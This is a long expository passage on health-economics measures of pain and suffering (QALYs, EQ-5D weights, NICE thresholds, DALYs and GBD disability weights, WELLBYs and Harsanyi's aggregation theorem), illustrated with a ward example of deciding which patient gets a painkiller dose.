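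Ana might call her pain extreme before the dose and moderate for six hours after it. The dose would then gain her 0.532 × 6/8,760, or about 0.00036 QALYs. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, which would justify spending about £9 to £13 on the dose. Ben, whose rating would fall from 5 to 3, might tick "moderate" both times, so the dose would gain him no QALYs. EuroQol introduced the five-level version partly to detect changes like his. But both versions cover only health on the day, so someone with migraine who fills in the form between attacks may be scored as perfectly healthy.

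### Trading years, taking risks and marking a line

Researchers get the weights by asking people to imagine living in a health state. In the time trade-off, a respondent compares ten years in that state with a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent has no preference between the two. If that happens at x years, the weight is x/10.

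The standard gamble applies economists' method of deriving utilities from gambles to health. Respondents imagine choosing between staying in a health state and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. The state's quality weight is the probability of a cure, p, at which they have no preference between the two.

On a rating scale, people mark the health state on a line from 0, the worst health they can imagine, to 100, the best, without giving anything up. They also have to mark being dead, because 0 doesn't stand for death. If they put the state at r and being dead at d, the state's weight is (r − d)/(100 − d).

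A person can give different answers about the same health state without contradicting herself. She might think a year of constant severe pain is 0.7 times as good as a healthy year, but care half as much about years six to ten as about the first five. Ten years in pain are then worth 0.7 × (5 + 2.5) = 5.25 to her. Five and a half healthy years are worth the same, because the first five count in full and the extra half-year counts as a quarter of a year. Her time trade-off weight is therefore 5.5 / 10 = 0.55.

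In the standard gamble, both options last ten years, so her impatience makes no difference, and if she were neutral about risk, her p would be 0.70. But she dreads dying, so she refuses the treatment unless it works at least 85 per cent of the time. On the line, she marks the state at 55 and being dead at 10, perhaps because she wants to leave room between them for other bad states.

| Method | Her answer | Weight | QALYs from a year without the pain |
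|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 5.5 healthy years equal 10 in pain | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Standard gamble | 85 per cent chance of a cure | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Rating scale | State at 55, dead at 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relief is worth about three times as much by the time trade-off or the rating scale as by the gamble. Health economists often find this order in practice, with the highest weights from gambles and the lowest from rating scales. An interviewer sees only the answers, so can't recover the 0.7 without making assumptions about how the respondent treats time, risk and the rating scale.

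According to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE asks in its manuals for weights from a representative sample of the UK public and for a method based on choices, which rules out a plain rating scale. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen and colleagues used a form of time trade-off. They interviewed 1,200 adults, who each valued ten health states. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 possible states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. NICE has used this value set in its standard analyses of treatments for adults since 27 August 2026, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026).

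### The comparison inside the unit

On everyone's scale, full health is 1 and being dead is 0. This resembles the zero-one rule, except that 0 represents death rather than the person's worst state, so the scale can extend below 0.

Fixing death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone implicitly compares the members of the public who value the health states. Suppose one respondent gives a painful state 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, for an average of 0.7. If a healthy year is worth twice as much to the first respondent as to the second, the first answer should get double weight, and the average falls to (2 × 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. The ordinary average is right only if a healthy year is worth the same to both. NICE makes the same assumption about patients, since it counts a year at 0.7 as 0.7 whoever lives it. Cheng and colleagues mention recent critics who doubt that answers to such questions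 can support comparisons between people.

The QALY counts a healthy year as 1 for everybody. Most of its defenders would call this a moral rule, so it doesn't matter to them that nobody has shown that healthy years are equally good for everyone. The rule prevents a public health service from favoring patients whose years would be more enjoyable, which would put cheerful patients ahead of gloomy ones and people with happy marriages ahead of the lonely.

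The objection is that years given equal value can differ in how much pain they contain. If Ana and Ben both report extreme pain and no other problem, both score 0.264 on the older scale, even if her pain is twice as bad as his. Maximising QALYs would give a health program no reason to treat her first. It isn't clear that equal treatment requires this, because giving equal consideration to everyone's pain would seem to mean helping the person in more pain. The defence is more convincing for choices about whose life to save than for choices about whose pain to relieve.

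NICE gives some QALYs more weight than others. It multiplies the QALY gain by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients with the condition lose a large enough number or share of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, and for ultra-rare diseases it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. But these adjustments depend on the disease, so NICE still counts two patients equally if they have the same disease and give the same answers on the health questionnaire.

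### States worse than being dead

Some people say they would rather die at once than spend any time in a particular health state. Such a state has a weight below 0, often partly because it involves severe pain. On the older scale, a person with moderate problems in all five respects scores 0.516. If the pain becomes extreme and nothing else changes, the score falls to −0.016.

A health state with a negative weight lowers the QALY total for as long as someone lives in it. Two years at −0.2 subtract 0.4 QALYs, so a treatment that only keeps someone alive in that state counts as a harm, and an earlier death counts as a gain. The patient may disagree, since the negative weight comes from members of the public who imagined being in the state.

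The ordinary time trade-off can't value these states, because no healthy life is short enough to be as bad. In the UK study from the 1990s, interviewers instead asked respondents to compare immediate death with ten years of life that began in the bad state and ended with x years of full health. If a respondent has no preference, the good years cancel out the bad ones:

q(10 − x) + x = 0, so q = −x/(10 − x)

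Someone who needs eight healthy years to make up for two bad ones gives the bad state a weight of −4. Someone who needs nine and three-quarter healthy years to make up for three bad months gives it −39. A few answers like the second would dominate an average, so the researchers rescaled the negative weights to −x/10, where x is the number of healthy years. This changes the two weights to −0.8 and −0.975.

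Rescaling reduces the measured value of relief. Replacing a year in the first respondent's state with a year in full health gains 5 QALYs on the raw weight, but only 1.8 on the rescaled one. If the alternative is to give somebody else three extra healthy years, rescaling makes relief the worse choice instead of the better one. The researchers had a sensible reason to limit the influence of odd answers, but doing so also limits the influence of people who meant what they said about agony.

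In the newer method, the composite time trade-off, a respondent valuing such a state imagines ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state, and says how many healthy years alone, x, would be just as good. Then 10 + 10q = x, so q = (x − 10)/10. A year counts the same above and below zero, so the values don't need rescaling. But x can't go below 0, so q can't go below −1, even for a respondent who would give up more than ten healthy years to avoid the bad state.

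The lowest weight in the new UK value set is −0.567, close to the old set's −0.594. The same answers score −0.733 in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* and −0.285 in an earlier value set for England, which NICE declined to use because of concerns about its data and modelling. A year in full health instead of the worst state therefore gains 1.567 QALYs by the new UK weights and 1.733 by the Nigerian ones. NICE defends separate national value sets on the grounds that people in different cultures see health states differently. That seems reasonable for a national health service, but a program that added up QALYs across countries would have to either apply one country's judgements to everyone or score identical answers differently depending on where the patient lived.

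Few people are in health states valued below zero at any one time. When Cheng and colleagues applied the new UK weights to 7,169 adults from a 2017 health survey in England, 1.2 per cent scored below zero, compared with 0.7 per cent under the earlier England weights. The survey covered only private households, not places such as care homes, so the true share is probably higher. Among people who described their health as very bad, the average weight was 0.243 under the UK weights and 0.313 under the England ones, and the difference came mainly from pain.

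### The same relief for fewer QALYs

The old and new UK value sets have similar lowest weights, but the average weight across all possible states is 0.137 in the old set and 0.322 in the new one, as Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026) report in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*. They recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new weights. The QALYs gained from cancer drugs rose by 12.5 per cent on average. For treatments that improve quality of life without extending life in other conditions, including migraine and ulcerative colitis, the gain fell by 37.5 per cent.

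For example, suppose an illness scores 0.4 untreated and 0.7 treated on the old weights, and 0.6 and 0.8 on the new ones. A year of treatment used to gain 0.3 QALYs and now gains 0.2. If that year of treatment costs £6,000, the cost per QALY rises from £20,000, which is below NICE's threshold range, to £30,000, which is in the middle of it. But an extra year of life with the untreated illness now counts as 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.4, which favours drugs that keep people alive.

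The patients' pain has not changed in this example. NICE argues that the new weights more accurately reflect what people care about today and come from better methods, and both claims are plausible. It also accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions may lose out. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has money at stake, but its analysis of 71 decisions agrees with NICE's own about which treatments do worse. Cheng and colleagues point out that no external standard exists for checking which value set is more accurate.

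The public's answers also depend on what researchers ask. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, observes that a value set comes from people's choices about their own health. When researchers ask how the health service should spend money on people near the end of life, many respondents put improving quality of life ahead of extending it. The new value set tends to shift decisions towards extending life.

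### Patients, the public and adaptation

People who live with a long-term condition often give it a higher weight than members of the public who imagine having it. When people imagine a disability, they tend to think about what they would lose and overlook what would stay the same. They also underestimate how much people adapt to a condition over time. People probably adapt less to pain than to losing mobility, because pain keeps drawing their attention.

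Some people conclude from adaptation that health services should use patients' values, because patients know what the condition is like. Others conclude that patients' values are less trustworthy than other people's. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to be content with very little, and that their contentment doesn't show they have enough. A patient who has given up hope of a life without pain might similarly give life with pain a high quality weight.

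The right conclusion depends on what has changed. Suppose Ana has chronic pain and her rating falls from 8 to 5 over a year. The pain may hurt less. It may hurt as much but distress her less, because she has found ways to live with it. Or the pain may be unchanged, but some much worse nights have changed what she means by the worst pain imaginable. If that worst pain is now 1.6 times as bad as before, her rating of the same pain will fall from 8 to 5. Her suffering has decreased in the first two cases but not in the third.

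Using patients' values wouldn't always help patients. Suppose the public values a year with a condition at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.8. Under the public's value, curing the condition for a year gains 0.5 QALYs, and so does extending life by a year with the condition. Under the patients' value, the cure gains 0.2 and the extra year gains 0.8. Patients who want relief therefore do better under the public's values, while those who need treatment to stay alive do better under their own. The usual argument for the public's values is that the public pays for the service and any of its members may fall ill. That is a good argument about who should decide, but it gives no reason to think the public is right about how much the condition hurts.

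### Disability and equal value of life years gained

Saving a disabled person's life gains fewer QALYs than saving the life of someone in full health. If two patients need the last intensive care bed and each would live ten more years with it, a patient in full health, with a weight of 1, would gain 10 QALYs, while a patient with a painful disability, with a weight of 0.6, would gain 6. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the patient already has the misfortune of a disability and would then lose the bed as a result. In 1992 the US federal government rejected Oregon's first plan for rationing Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, over legal concerns that it discriminated against disabled people.

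NICE assesses treatments and doesn't tell doctors which patient to save. But when a drug extends the lives of people with a disabling disease, each added year still counts as only 0.6 of a year in full health. Critics of this low weight face a difficulty, because it is also the reason relief has value in the calculation. If a year in chronic pain counted as 1, out of respect for the people who live with it, relieving the pain would gain no QALYs.

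The equal value of life years gained is a measure meant to avoid this. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, reports it alongside the QALY. The measure gives every year of life that a treatment adds the same weight, about 0.85, roughly the average for the general population. For the years patients would have lived anyway, it counts improvements in quality of life as the QALY does. A drug that adds two years to the life of someone whose quality of life is rated 0.5 gains 1.0 QALY, but 1.7 on the equal-value measure, the same as for anyone else.

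However, the equal-value measure does not count pain during the added years. If a second drug adds the same two years but also relieves pain and raises the weight during them to 0.8, it gains 1.6 QALYs, compared with 1.0 for the first drug. Both drugs score 1.7 on the equal-value measure. An added year in a state weighted at −0.2 would also score 0.85. This drawback may be acceptable for the sake of protecting disabled patients, especially if a committee also looks at the QALYs. If the measure were used alone, though, a drug company would get no credit for making the added years less painful.

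### Life satisfaction as the unit

Some economists would replace the health questionnaire with a question about satisfaction with life as a whole. Their unit, the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance valued it at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. People living with a condition rate their own lives, so nobody has to imagine the condition or trade it against death. Their ratings also reflect grief and loneliness, which the EQ-5D records only if people report them as anxiety or depression.

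If a year of effective treatment raised Ana's satisfaction from 5 to 6 and Ben's from 4 to 6, it would be worth one WELLBY to her and two to him. Adding these points treats one of Ben's as equal to one of Ana's, as the ward program did with raw pain ratings. People who have adapted to their pain may also gain few points from losing it. The scale has no agreed point for being dead, so comparing relief with longer life requires a further assumption. Keeping someone alive for a year at 4 adds four WELLBYs if being dead counts as 0, but only two if it counts as 2. The unit is too coarse to help with the single dose on the ward, since six hours of relief would probably not change either patient's satisfaction with life.

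## Disability weights and what they leave out

Unlike the QALY, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) counts lost health, so a lower total is better, as it would be for a measure of suffering. Researchers developed the DALY in the 1990s for the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease and injury. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation now runs the study, and the World Health Organization, health ministries and funding bodies use its rankings when they set priorities.

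### Counting lost years

One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, either because somebody died early or because somebody lived in poor health. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, set out the two parts of the sum. Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years that people of that age could still expect to live. Years lived with disability are the number of people in a health state multiplied by its disability weight, which is 0 for full health and 1 for a loss equivalent to death. Together:

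DALYs = Σₐ Dₐ Lₐ + Σⱼ Nⱼ wⱼ

Here Dₐ is the number of deaths at age a, Lₐ is the standard number of years remaining at that age, Nⱼ is the average number of people in state j during the year, and wⱼ is the weight of that state. "Disability" covers any loss of health, however short, so a headache counts.

*Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* (Husøy, Adarmouch and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight for a migraine attack as 0.441. Suppose 1,000 people in a town have migraine and spend 5 per cent of their time in an attack. On average, 50 of them are having an attack at any moment, so migraine causes 50 × 0.441, or about 22, DALYs a year. GBD attributes no deaths to migraine, so this is the total. It equals the loss from one death at an age when people can expect 22 more years. A treatment that halved the time people spent in attacks would avert about 11 DALYs a year.

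### From expert panels to the public

For the first version of GBD, public health experts sorted conditions into six classes by how much they limited everyday activities, and gave each class a weight. In the 1996 revision, ten health experts valued 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026) reports that they assessed 22 of the conditions in detail and placed the rest by analogy.

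Their method was the person trade-off, which asks how many people would have to benefit from one programme to make it as valuable as another. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (2026) describes the two forms the experts used. The first compares giving an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people with giving it to n people who have some condition. An expert who finds the programmes equally good when n is 2,000 values a year with the condition at half a healthy year, so the condition's weight is 0.5. The second compares extending those 1,000 healthy lives with curing n people of the condition for a year, and the weight is 1,000/n.

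The two forms can easily conflict. Someone who thinks that a disabled person's life is as worth saving as anyone else's will answer 1,000 to the first question, which gives the condition a weight of 0 and makes curing it worthless. The same person will probably answer the second question with a larger number, which gives the condition a positive weight. Critics also objected that a few professionals, mostly from rich countries, had set weights for illnesses that mainly affect people in poor ones.

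GBD replaced these weights in its 2010 edition. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, surveyed 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries online. In the main question, a paired comparison, respondents read short, non-technical descriptions of two imaginary people in different health states and said which was healthier. The researchers chose this format partly because people with no schooling could answer it. The survey software drew the pairs at random, and respondents gave 379,492 answers about 220 states.

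### Turning disagreement into distance

Each answer shows only which of two states somebody thinks healthier. The distance between the states comes from how often people disagree. If nearly everyone thinks A is healthier than B, the statistical model places the two far apart, and if opinion is evenly divided, it places them together:

P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(hₐ − h_b)

Here hₐ and h_b are the positions of the two states on a scale of health, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. At a distance of 0, 50 per cent of people choose A; at 0.5, 69 per cent do; and at 1, 84 per cent do. So if 69 per cent of people think A is healthier than B, and 69 per cent think B is healthier than C, the model puts A and C one unit apart and predicts that 84 per cent will think A is healthier than C. The researchers fit the positions of all the states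 at once. Machine-learning systems can infer scores from people's choices between two options in much the same way.

Unlike rating scales, this method doesn't require respondents to give a number, so it doesn't matter that one person's 8 is another's 5. Nor do they have to imagine the worst pain possible. But the method works only if respondents disagree about some pairs. If everyone ranked every pair in the same order, researchers could work out the order of the states but not the distances between them.

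It also treats agreement about which person is healthier as a sign of a large difference in health, but people can agree about small differences too. Almost everyone would say that a person with a mild backache is healthier than a person with the same backache and a slight itch. Taken alone, that comparison would suggest a large difference, although the itch hardly matters. Comparing each state with many others reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

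Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their minds. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, looked at 7,810 respondents who saw the same pair of states in their first and fifteenth questions. Only 71 per cent gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would have produced. The distances therefore depend partly on how carefully people read the descriptions.

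### Fixing the ends of the scale

Paired comparisons can show that one state is further from a second than from a third, but they don't show how bad any of them is compared with death. To measure that, the website survey included what Salomon and colleagues call population health equivalence questions, covering 30 of the states. In the later European version, respondents choose which of two health programmes produces the greater health benefit overall. One prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills them quickly. The other prevents a number between 1,500 and 10,000 from getting a non-fatal illness that causes lifelong health problems. If respondents are evenly split when the second programme helps 3,000 people, the weight of the non-fatal illness is 1,000/3,000, or 0.33.

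The researchers then fitted a straight line between these weights and the positions from the paired comparisons, and used it to place all the states:

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + b·h

The left-hand side can take any value, but w always stays between 0 and 1, so no health state, however painful, can count as worse than death, as a few do on the QALY scale. The formula also compresses the severe end of the scale. A step along h that raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.73 raises a weight of 0.88 only to about 0.95. The limit on w has one advantage for an objective. When someone who is suffering dies, a raw total of suffering falls, but a DALY total rises because a year lost to death always counts for more than a year in any state of health.

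The equivalence questions are the weakest part of the method. When Haagsma and colleagues put them to people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, increasing the second programme's beneficiaries from 1,500 to 10,000 should have persuaded many respondents to choose it. The share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated and 19 among the most educated. The answers also varied little with the severity of the illness. Salomon and colleagues concluded that many people had probably answered at random, so they set these answers aside and again used the earlier website answers to fix the ends of the 2013 scale. Those earlier answers came from people who had chosen to take part, and 93 per cent of the website's respondents had been through higher education.

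Another method includes the ends of the scale in the comparisons. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, added "full health" and "being dead" to the list of states, so that a model could place every state on the scale using paired comparisons alone. This is simpler, but it is a little odd to ask whether a dead person is healthier than a living one. Almost everyone will presumably give the same answer, so the answers give little information about how far apart the two states are.

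### Agreement between countries

The countries agreed more than many critics expected. In the 2012 study, each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The correlation was 0.89 between Tanzania, which had the least educated respondents, and the web survey, which had the most educated. The four European countries also agreed closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. Salomon and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that judgements of disability must vary widely between cultures.

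That conclusion seems right for the broad order of the states, but a correlation can be high even when many weights differ substantially. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) surveyed 37,318 people in Japan and found a high correlation with the GBD weights, yet 55 of the 226 states they compared had weights that differed by more than a factor of two. The household surveys also left out the equivalence questions, so they don't show whether countries agree on how bad any state is compared with death. And the correlations compare averages, which can be identical in two countries even when people within each disagree strongly.

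Differences in wording sometimes affected the weights more than differences between countries did. Complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033 under its original description, which didn't mention social effects. When the researchers added difficulty communicating and relating to other people, the weight rose to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. Both weights rose about sixfold, even though the people with these conditions were no worse off than before.

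### One weight for every case

GBD gives every case of a health state the same weight. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, a GBD 2021 study, explains that the same weights apply at every age, in both sexes and in every country. Differences between individuals affect the weight only through levels of severity. In the 2013 set, low back pain without leg pain has a weight of 0.020 if it is mild, 0.054 if moderate, 0.272 if severe and 0.372 if most severe.

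Suppose Ana and Ben both have low back pain, and a nurse classes hers as severe and his as moderate. The only available dose of painkiller would move her from severe to moderate, or him from moderate to mild, for six hours. Her weight would fall by 0.218 and his by 0.034, so a program that minimises DALYs would give her the dose. If the nurse had classed Ben's pain as severe too, both weights would fall by 0.218 and the program would rank the two patients equally, because everyone in a class gets the same weight. The result depends heavily on where the nurse divides moderate from severe pain, because the weight of severe pain is five times that of moderate pain.

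Using the same weight for everyone with a condition may do little harm when the population is large. Suppose the true losses of people with severe back pain average 0.272 and typically differ from that by 0.15. For a single patient, a weight of 0.272 is typically wrong by more than half its value. For 10,000 patients, the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel if they are independent of one another, so the total of 2,720 is typically wrong by only about 15 (0.15 × √10,000), or 0.6 per cent. A government could accept an error of that size when deciding whether back pain or asthma causes its people a greater loss of health.

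The errors don't cancel if the weight is wrong on average. If the description of severe back pain leaves out the depression that often accompanies it, and the true average is 0.35 rather than 0.272, the total for 10,000 people is 780 too low, and surveying more patients will not correct it. An average that is correct for everyone with a condition can also be too low for the people who receive a treatment, since patients who reach a hospital are likely to be in more pain than those who stay at home. The weights are useless for choosing between two patients in the same class, because that choice depends on how the patients differ from the average.

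The published uncertainty intervals measure how uncertain the researchers are about the average weight, not these individual differences. For the most severe back pain without leg pain, the interval runs from 0.250 to 0.506. The researchers estimated it by redrawing samples from their data 1,000 times and recalculating the weight each time. A bigger survey could narrow the interval even if patients differed just as much.

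### Health loss and welfare loss

Salomon and colleagues chose to ask who was healthier instead of who was worse off. They distinguish health loss, a reduction in how well a person's body and mind function, from welfare loss, which includes everything else that makes the person's life go worse. The same injury might reduce someone's welfare far more in a country without disability insurance, even though the loss of health is the same. Salomon and colleagues expected people in different societies to agree more about health than about welfare. They also point out that many governments treat health as a special responsibility, and that 135 national constitutions mention health.

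This is a reasonable choice for a study that compares the health of nations, but it makes the DALY a poor measure of suffering. Primary infertility had a weight of 0.18 in the previous set and 0.011 in the 2012 one, so it now adds only about four days of lost healthy life per person per year to the DALY total, however much grief it causes. The weight of blindness fell from 0.60 to about 0.20, and the researchers think the change from measuring welfare to measuring health may be part of the reason.

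Health can also be bad without much suffering. In the 2013 weights, a year of severe dementia counts for 0.449 and a year spent entirely in a migraine attack for 0.441. Most people would probably expect the migraine to involve more suffering, even if they agreed that the person with dementia was less healthy. A manic episode counts for 0.492, though some people enjoy parts of it.

The line between health and welfare is also hard to keep to. The social isolation that raised the weight of deafness depends largely on how other people behave, which sounds more like welfare than health. Yet even the researchers found the earlier weight, which left isolation out, surprisingly low.

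### Pain relief for the dying

For people dying of cancer or of kidney or liver disease, GBD has one weight for those with medication and another for those without. The table compares these weights with those for some other states that involve pain, all from the 2013 set.

| Health state | Disability weight | 95 per cent uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate low back pain | 0.054 | 0.035–0.079 |
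| Most severe low back pain, with leg pain | 0.384 | 0.256–0.518 |
| Migraine attack | 0.441 | 0.294–0.588 |
| Worst level of disfigurement | 0.405 | 0.275–0.546 |
| Worst level of disfigurement, with itch or pain | 0.576 | 0.401–0.731 |
| Terminal illness, with medication | 0.540 | 0.377–0.687 |
| Terminal illness, without medication | 0.569 | 0.389–0.727 |

Medication lowers the disability weight of terminal illness by only 0.029. In the 2012 set the difference was 0.011 (0.519 without medication, 0.508 with it). Giving 100 dying patients medication for their last three months would avert 100 × 0.25 × 0.029, or about 0.7 DALYs. Curing one person's moderate backache for a year averts 0.054 DALYs, nearly twice as much as medicating a dying patient for a year. Keeping one dying patient alive for another year without medication would avert about 0.43 DALYs, as much as a year of medication for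 15 patients.

Disability weights imply that pain relief does little for people who are dying, which is hard to believe. On the older UK scale for QALYs, reducing extreme pain to moderate pain for a year gains 0.532 QALYs, about 18 times the benefit that the disability weights imply for dying people. The states are not the same, and medication doesn't always work, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

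A more likely explanation is that respondents were asked which of two people was healthier. A dying person who has morphine isn't much healthier than one who doesn't, but may suffer far less. Few respondents can have compared these two descriptions directly, since the 2012 study collected only about 16 answers on average for each possible pair of states. They mostly compared a dying person with somebody who had an unrelated condition, and in most such pairs the dying person is less healthy, with or without medication.

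In other cases, pain can raise the weight. Itch or pain adds 0.171 to the weight for the worst level of disfigurement and 0.121 to the weight for the level below it. Leg pain adds only 0.012 to the weight for the most severe back pain. How much a pain adds therefore depends on the rest of the description, and it seems to add least when the rest is already very bad. An optimiser that minimised DALYs would treat a large number of people with back pain before it spent money on palliative care.

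### Several conditions at once

People often have more than one condition, and adding the weights could give a total above 1. GBD therefore multiplies the shares of health that each condition leaves:

w = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) … (1 − wₙ)

A person with a migraine attack and the most severe back pain with leg pain keeps 0.559 × 0.616, or 0.344, of full health. The combined weight is 0.656, whereas adding the two weights would give 0.825. For whole populations, GBD researchers first estimate each condition's burden separately. *The epidemiology and burden of ten mental disorders* describes how they then simulate people with several conditions at once and use the results to scale the separate burdens down.

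The rule sensibly keeps totals below 1, but it makes relief count for less in people who have another condition. Ending the migraine attack lowers the weight by 0.441 in someone who is otherwise healthy, but by only 0.272 (0.656 − 0.384) in someone who also has the back pain. If one tablet could end the attack in either of them, a program using these weights would give it to the healthier person.

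That might be right if a severe pain made a second pain less noticeable. But pains can also make each other worse, for instance when one prevents sleep and exhaustion makes the other harder to bear. The formula applies the same pattern to every pair of conditions, however they interact. Researchers could test it for pain by asking people with two painful conditions how much better they felt when one condition stopped.

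### Revisions and criticisms since 2025

The 2023 edition of GBD, published in October 2025 as *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, covers 204 countries and territories and still measures overall burden in DALYs. It improved one part of the headache calculation by letting estimates of time spent in pain vary by age and sex. But Husøy and colleagues point out that GBD still uses headache descriptions written for the 2010 edition and weights last revised for the 2013 edition.

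They doubt that a migraine should count for almost 12 times as much as a tension-type headache, which has a weight of 0.037. The description of migraine mentions severe, throbbing pain, nausea and sometimes staying in bed, while the description of tension-type headache mentions a moderate headache that also affects the neck. Yet many people with tension-type headache say their pain throbs and gets worse when they move. If the descriptions exaggerate the difference between typical cases, the weights exaggerate it too.

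GBD also counts no health loss from migraine between attacks, though many people worry about the next one or avoid possible triggers. Each of the 1,000 people in the town loses 0.05 × 0.441, or 0.022, DALYs a year to attacks. If the worry had the same weight as a mild anxiety disorder, 0.030, and lasted for the other 95 per cent of the time, each would lose another 0.0285 DALYs a year, more than they lose to attacks. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much a small weight can matter when it applies for most of the year.

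Cluster headache is missing from GBD. Husøy and colleagues describe it as highly damaging to the people who have it, but fewer than one person in 1,000 does, so reliable estimates would need surveys of more than 100,000 people. Leaving it out hardly changes a national total of lost health, but could matter more for a total of suffering if the worst pains are many times worse than ordinary ones.

Before a condition can enter GBD, specialists have to agree on how to define it and write a description that the public can understand. *Lay descriptions of painful temporomandibular disorders* (2026) proposes descriptions for painful jaw disorders, which don't yet have a surveyed weight. Its provisional estimate of their weight is about 0.03, close to the weight of tension-type headache.

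Other critics object to using the same weights everywhere. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town whose weights differed significantly from the 2010 set. *One cancer, two stories* (2026) compares two estimates of the burden of stomach cancer in South Korea. It says that uniform weights make countries comparable but can produce implausible local results. National weights would not solve the problem for individuals, because each patient's condition would still be weighted by an average of other people's judgments.

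Asking patients brings in more of their own experience, but it raises the problem of adaptation. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) calculates weights from EQ-5D answers given by 29,770 injured people. *Pediatric disability weights following injury based on patient-reported data* (Dipnall, Rivara and colleagues, 2026) does similar work for children, with small samples from high-income countries. Husøy and colleagues say that existing surveys of 75,000 people could support new headache weights, but that relying on what affected people report would be a major change for GBD. Even then, the weight for each type of headache or injury would be an average of patients' answers, so two people with the same broken hip would still count as having lost the same amount of health.

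## Adding up severity, duration and people

Even if researchers solved these problems and could put everyone's pain on one scale, with a common unit and a true zero, the program on the ward would still need a rule for combining the scores. The obvious rule is to add them, and the best-known argument for doing so comes from Harsanyi.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns a fixed group of people who face options with uncertain outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises in terms of which options are better:

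1. For each person, the ranking of options by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which require consistency between gambles.
2. The overall ranking of options obeys the same axioms.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

From these premises it follows that a weighted sum represents the overall ranking:

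W(x) = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in outcome x, on a scale derived from gambles, and the weights wᵢ are all positive. The better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected W. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the result in several other ways.

The ward example shows roughly why the premises lead to a sum. Suppose the nurse can split the dose, and half a dose is exactly as good for each patient as an even chance of the whole dose. Giving each patient half is then as good for both as tossing a coin for the whole dose, so the third premise implies that the two options are equally good overall. The second premise implies that the value of the coin toss is midway between the value of treating Ana and the value of treating Ben, so the value of splitting the dose is also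 midway. Repeating this for other splits shows that overall value changes at a constant rate as utility shifts from one patient to the other, as in a weighted sum.

Someone who cares about equality may object that the coin toss leaves one patient with nothing, while the split gives both something. Greaves notes that this is a reason to reject the third premise for gambles. Other critics reject the second premise. If the dose would help both patients equally, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to Ana, but under expected utility theory the toss can't rank above both of its possible results. These are serious objections to a rule for sharing out medicine, but they matter less to a measure of how much suffering there is, because an unfair distribution need not contain more suffering than a fair one.

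The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the exchange rate k has to come from somewhere else. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, W stays the same. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that we can absorb the weights into the utilities and write a plain sum, so a sum without visible weights doesn't necessarily count everyone equally. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights, but only by adding further conditions.

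*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem to reward design. The weights must be the same in every state and under every policy, so a program that gave Ben's utility extra weight at night would violate one of the premises. The paper adds that the theorem fails when people's rankings depend on their own subjective probabilities. If Ana and Ben disagree about how likely the drug is to work, for example, the argument for a weighted sum may no longer apply.

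### What the theorem adds up

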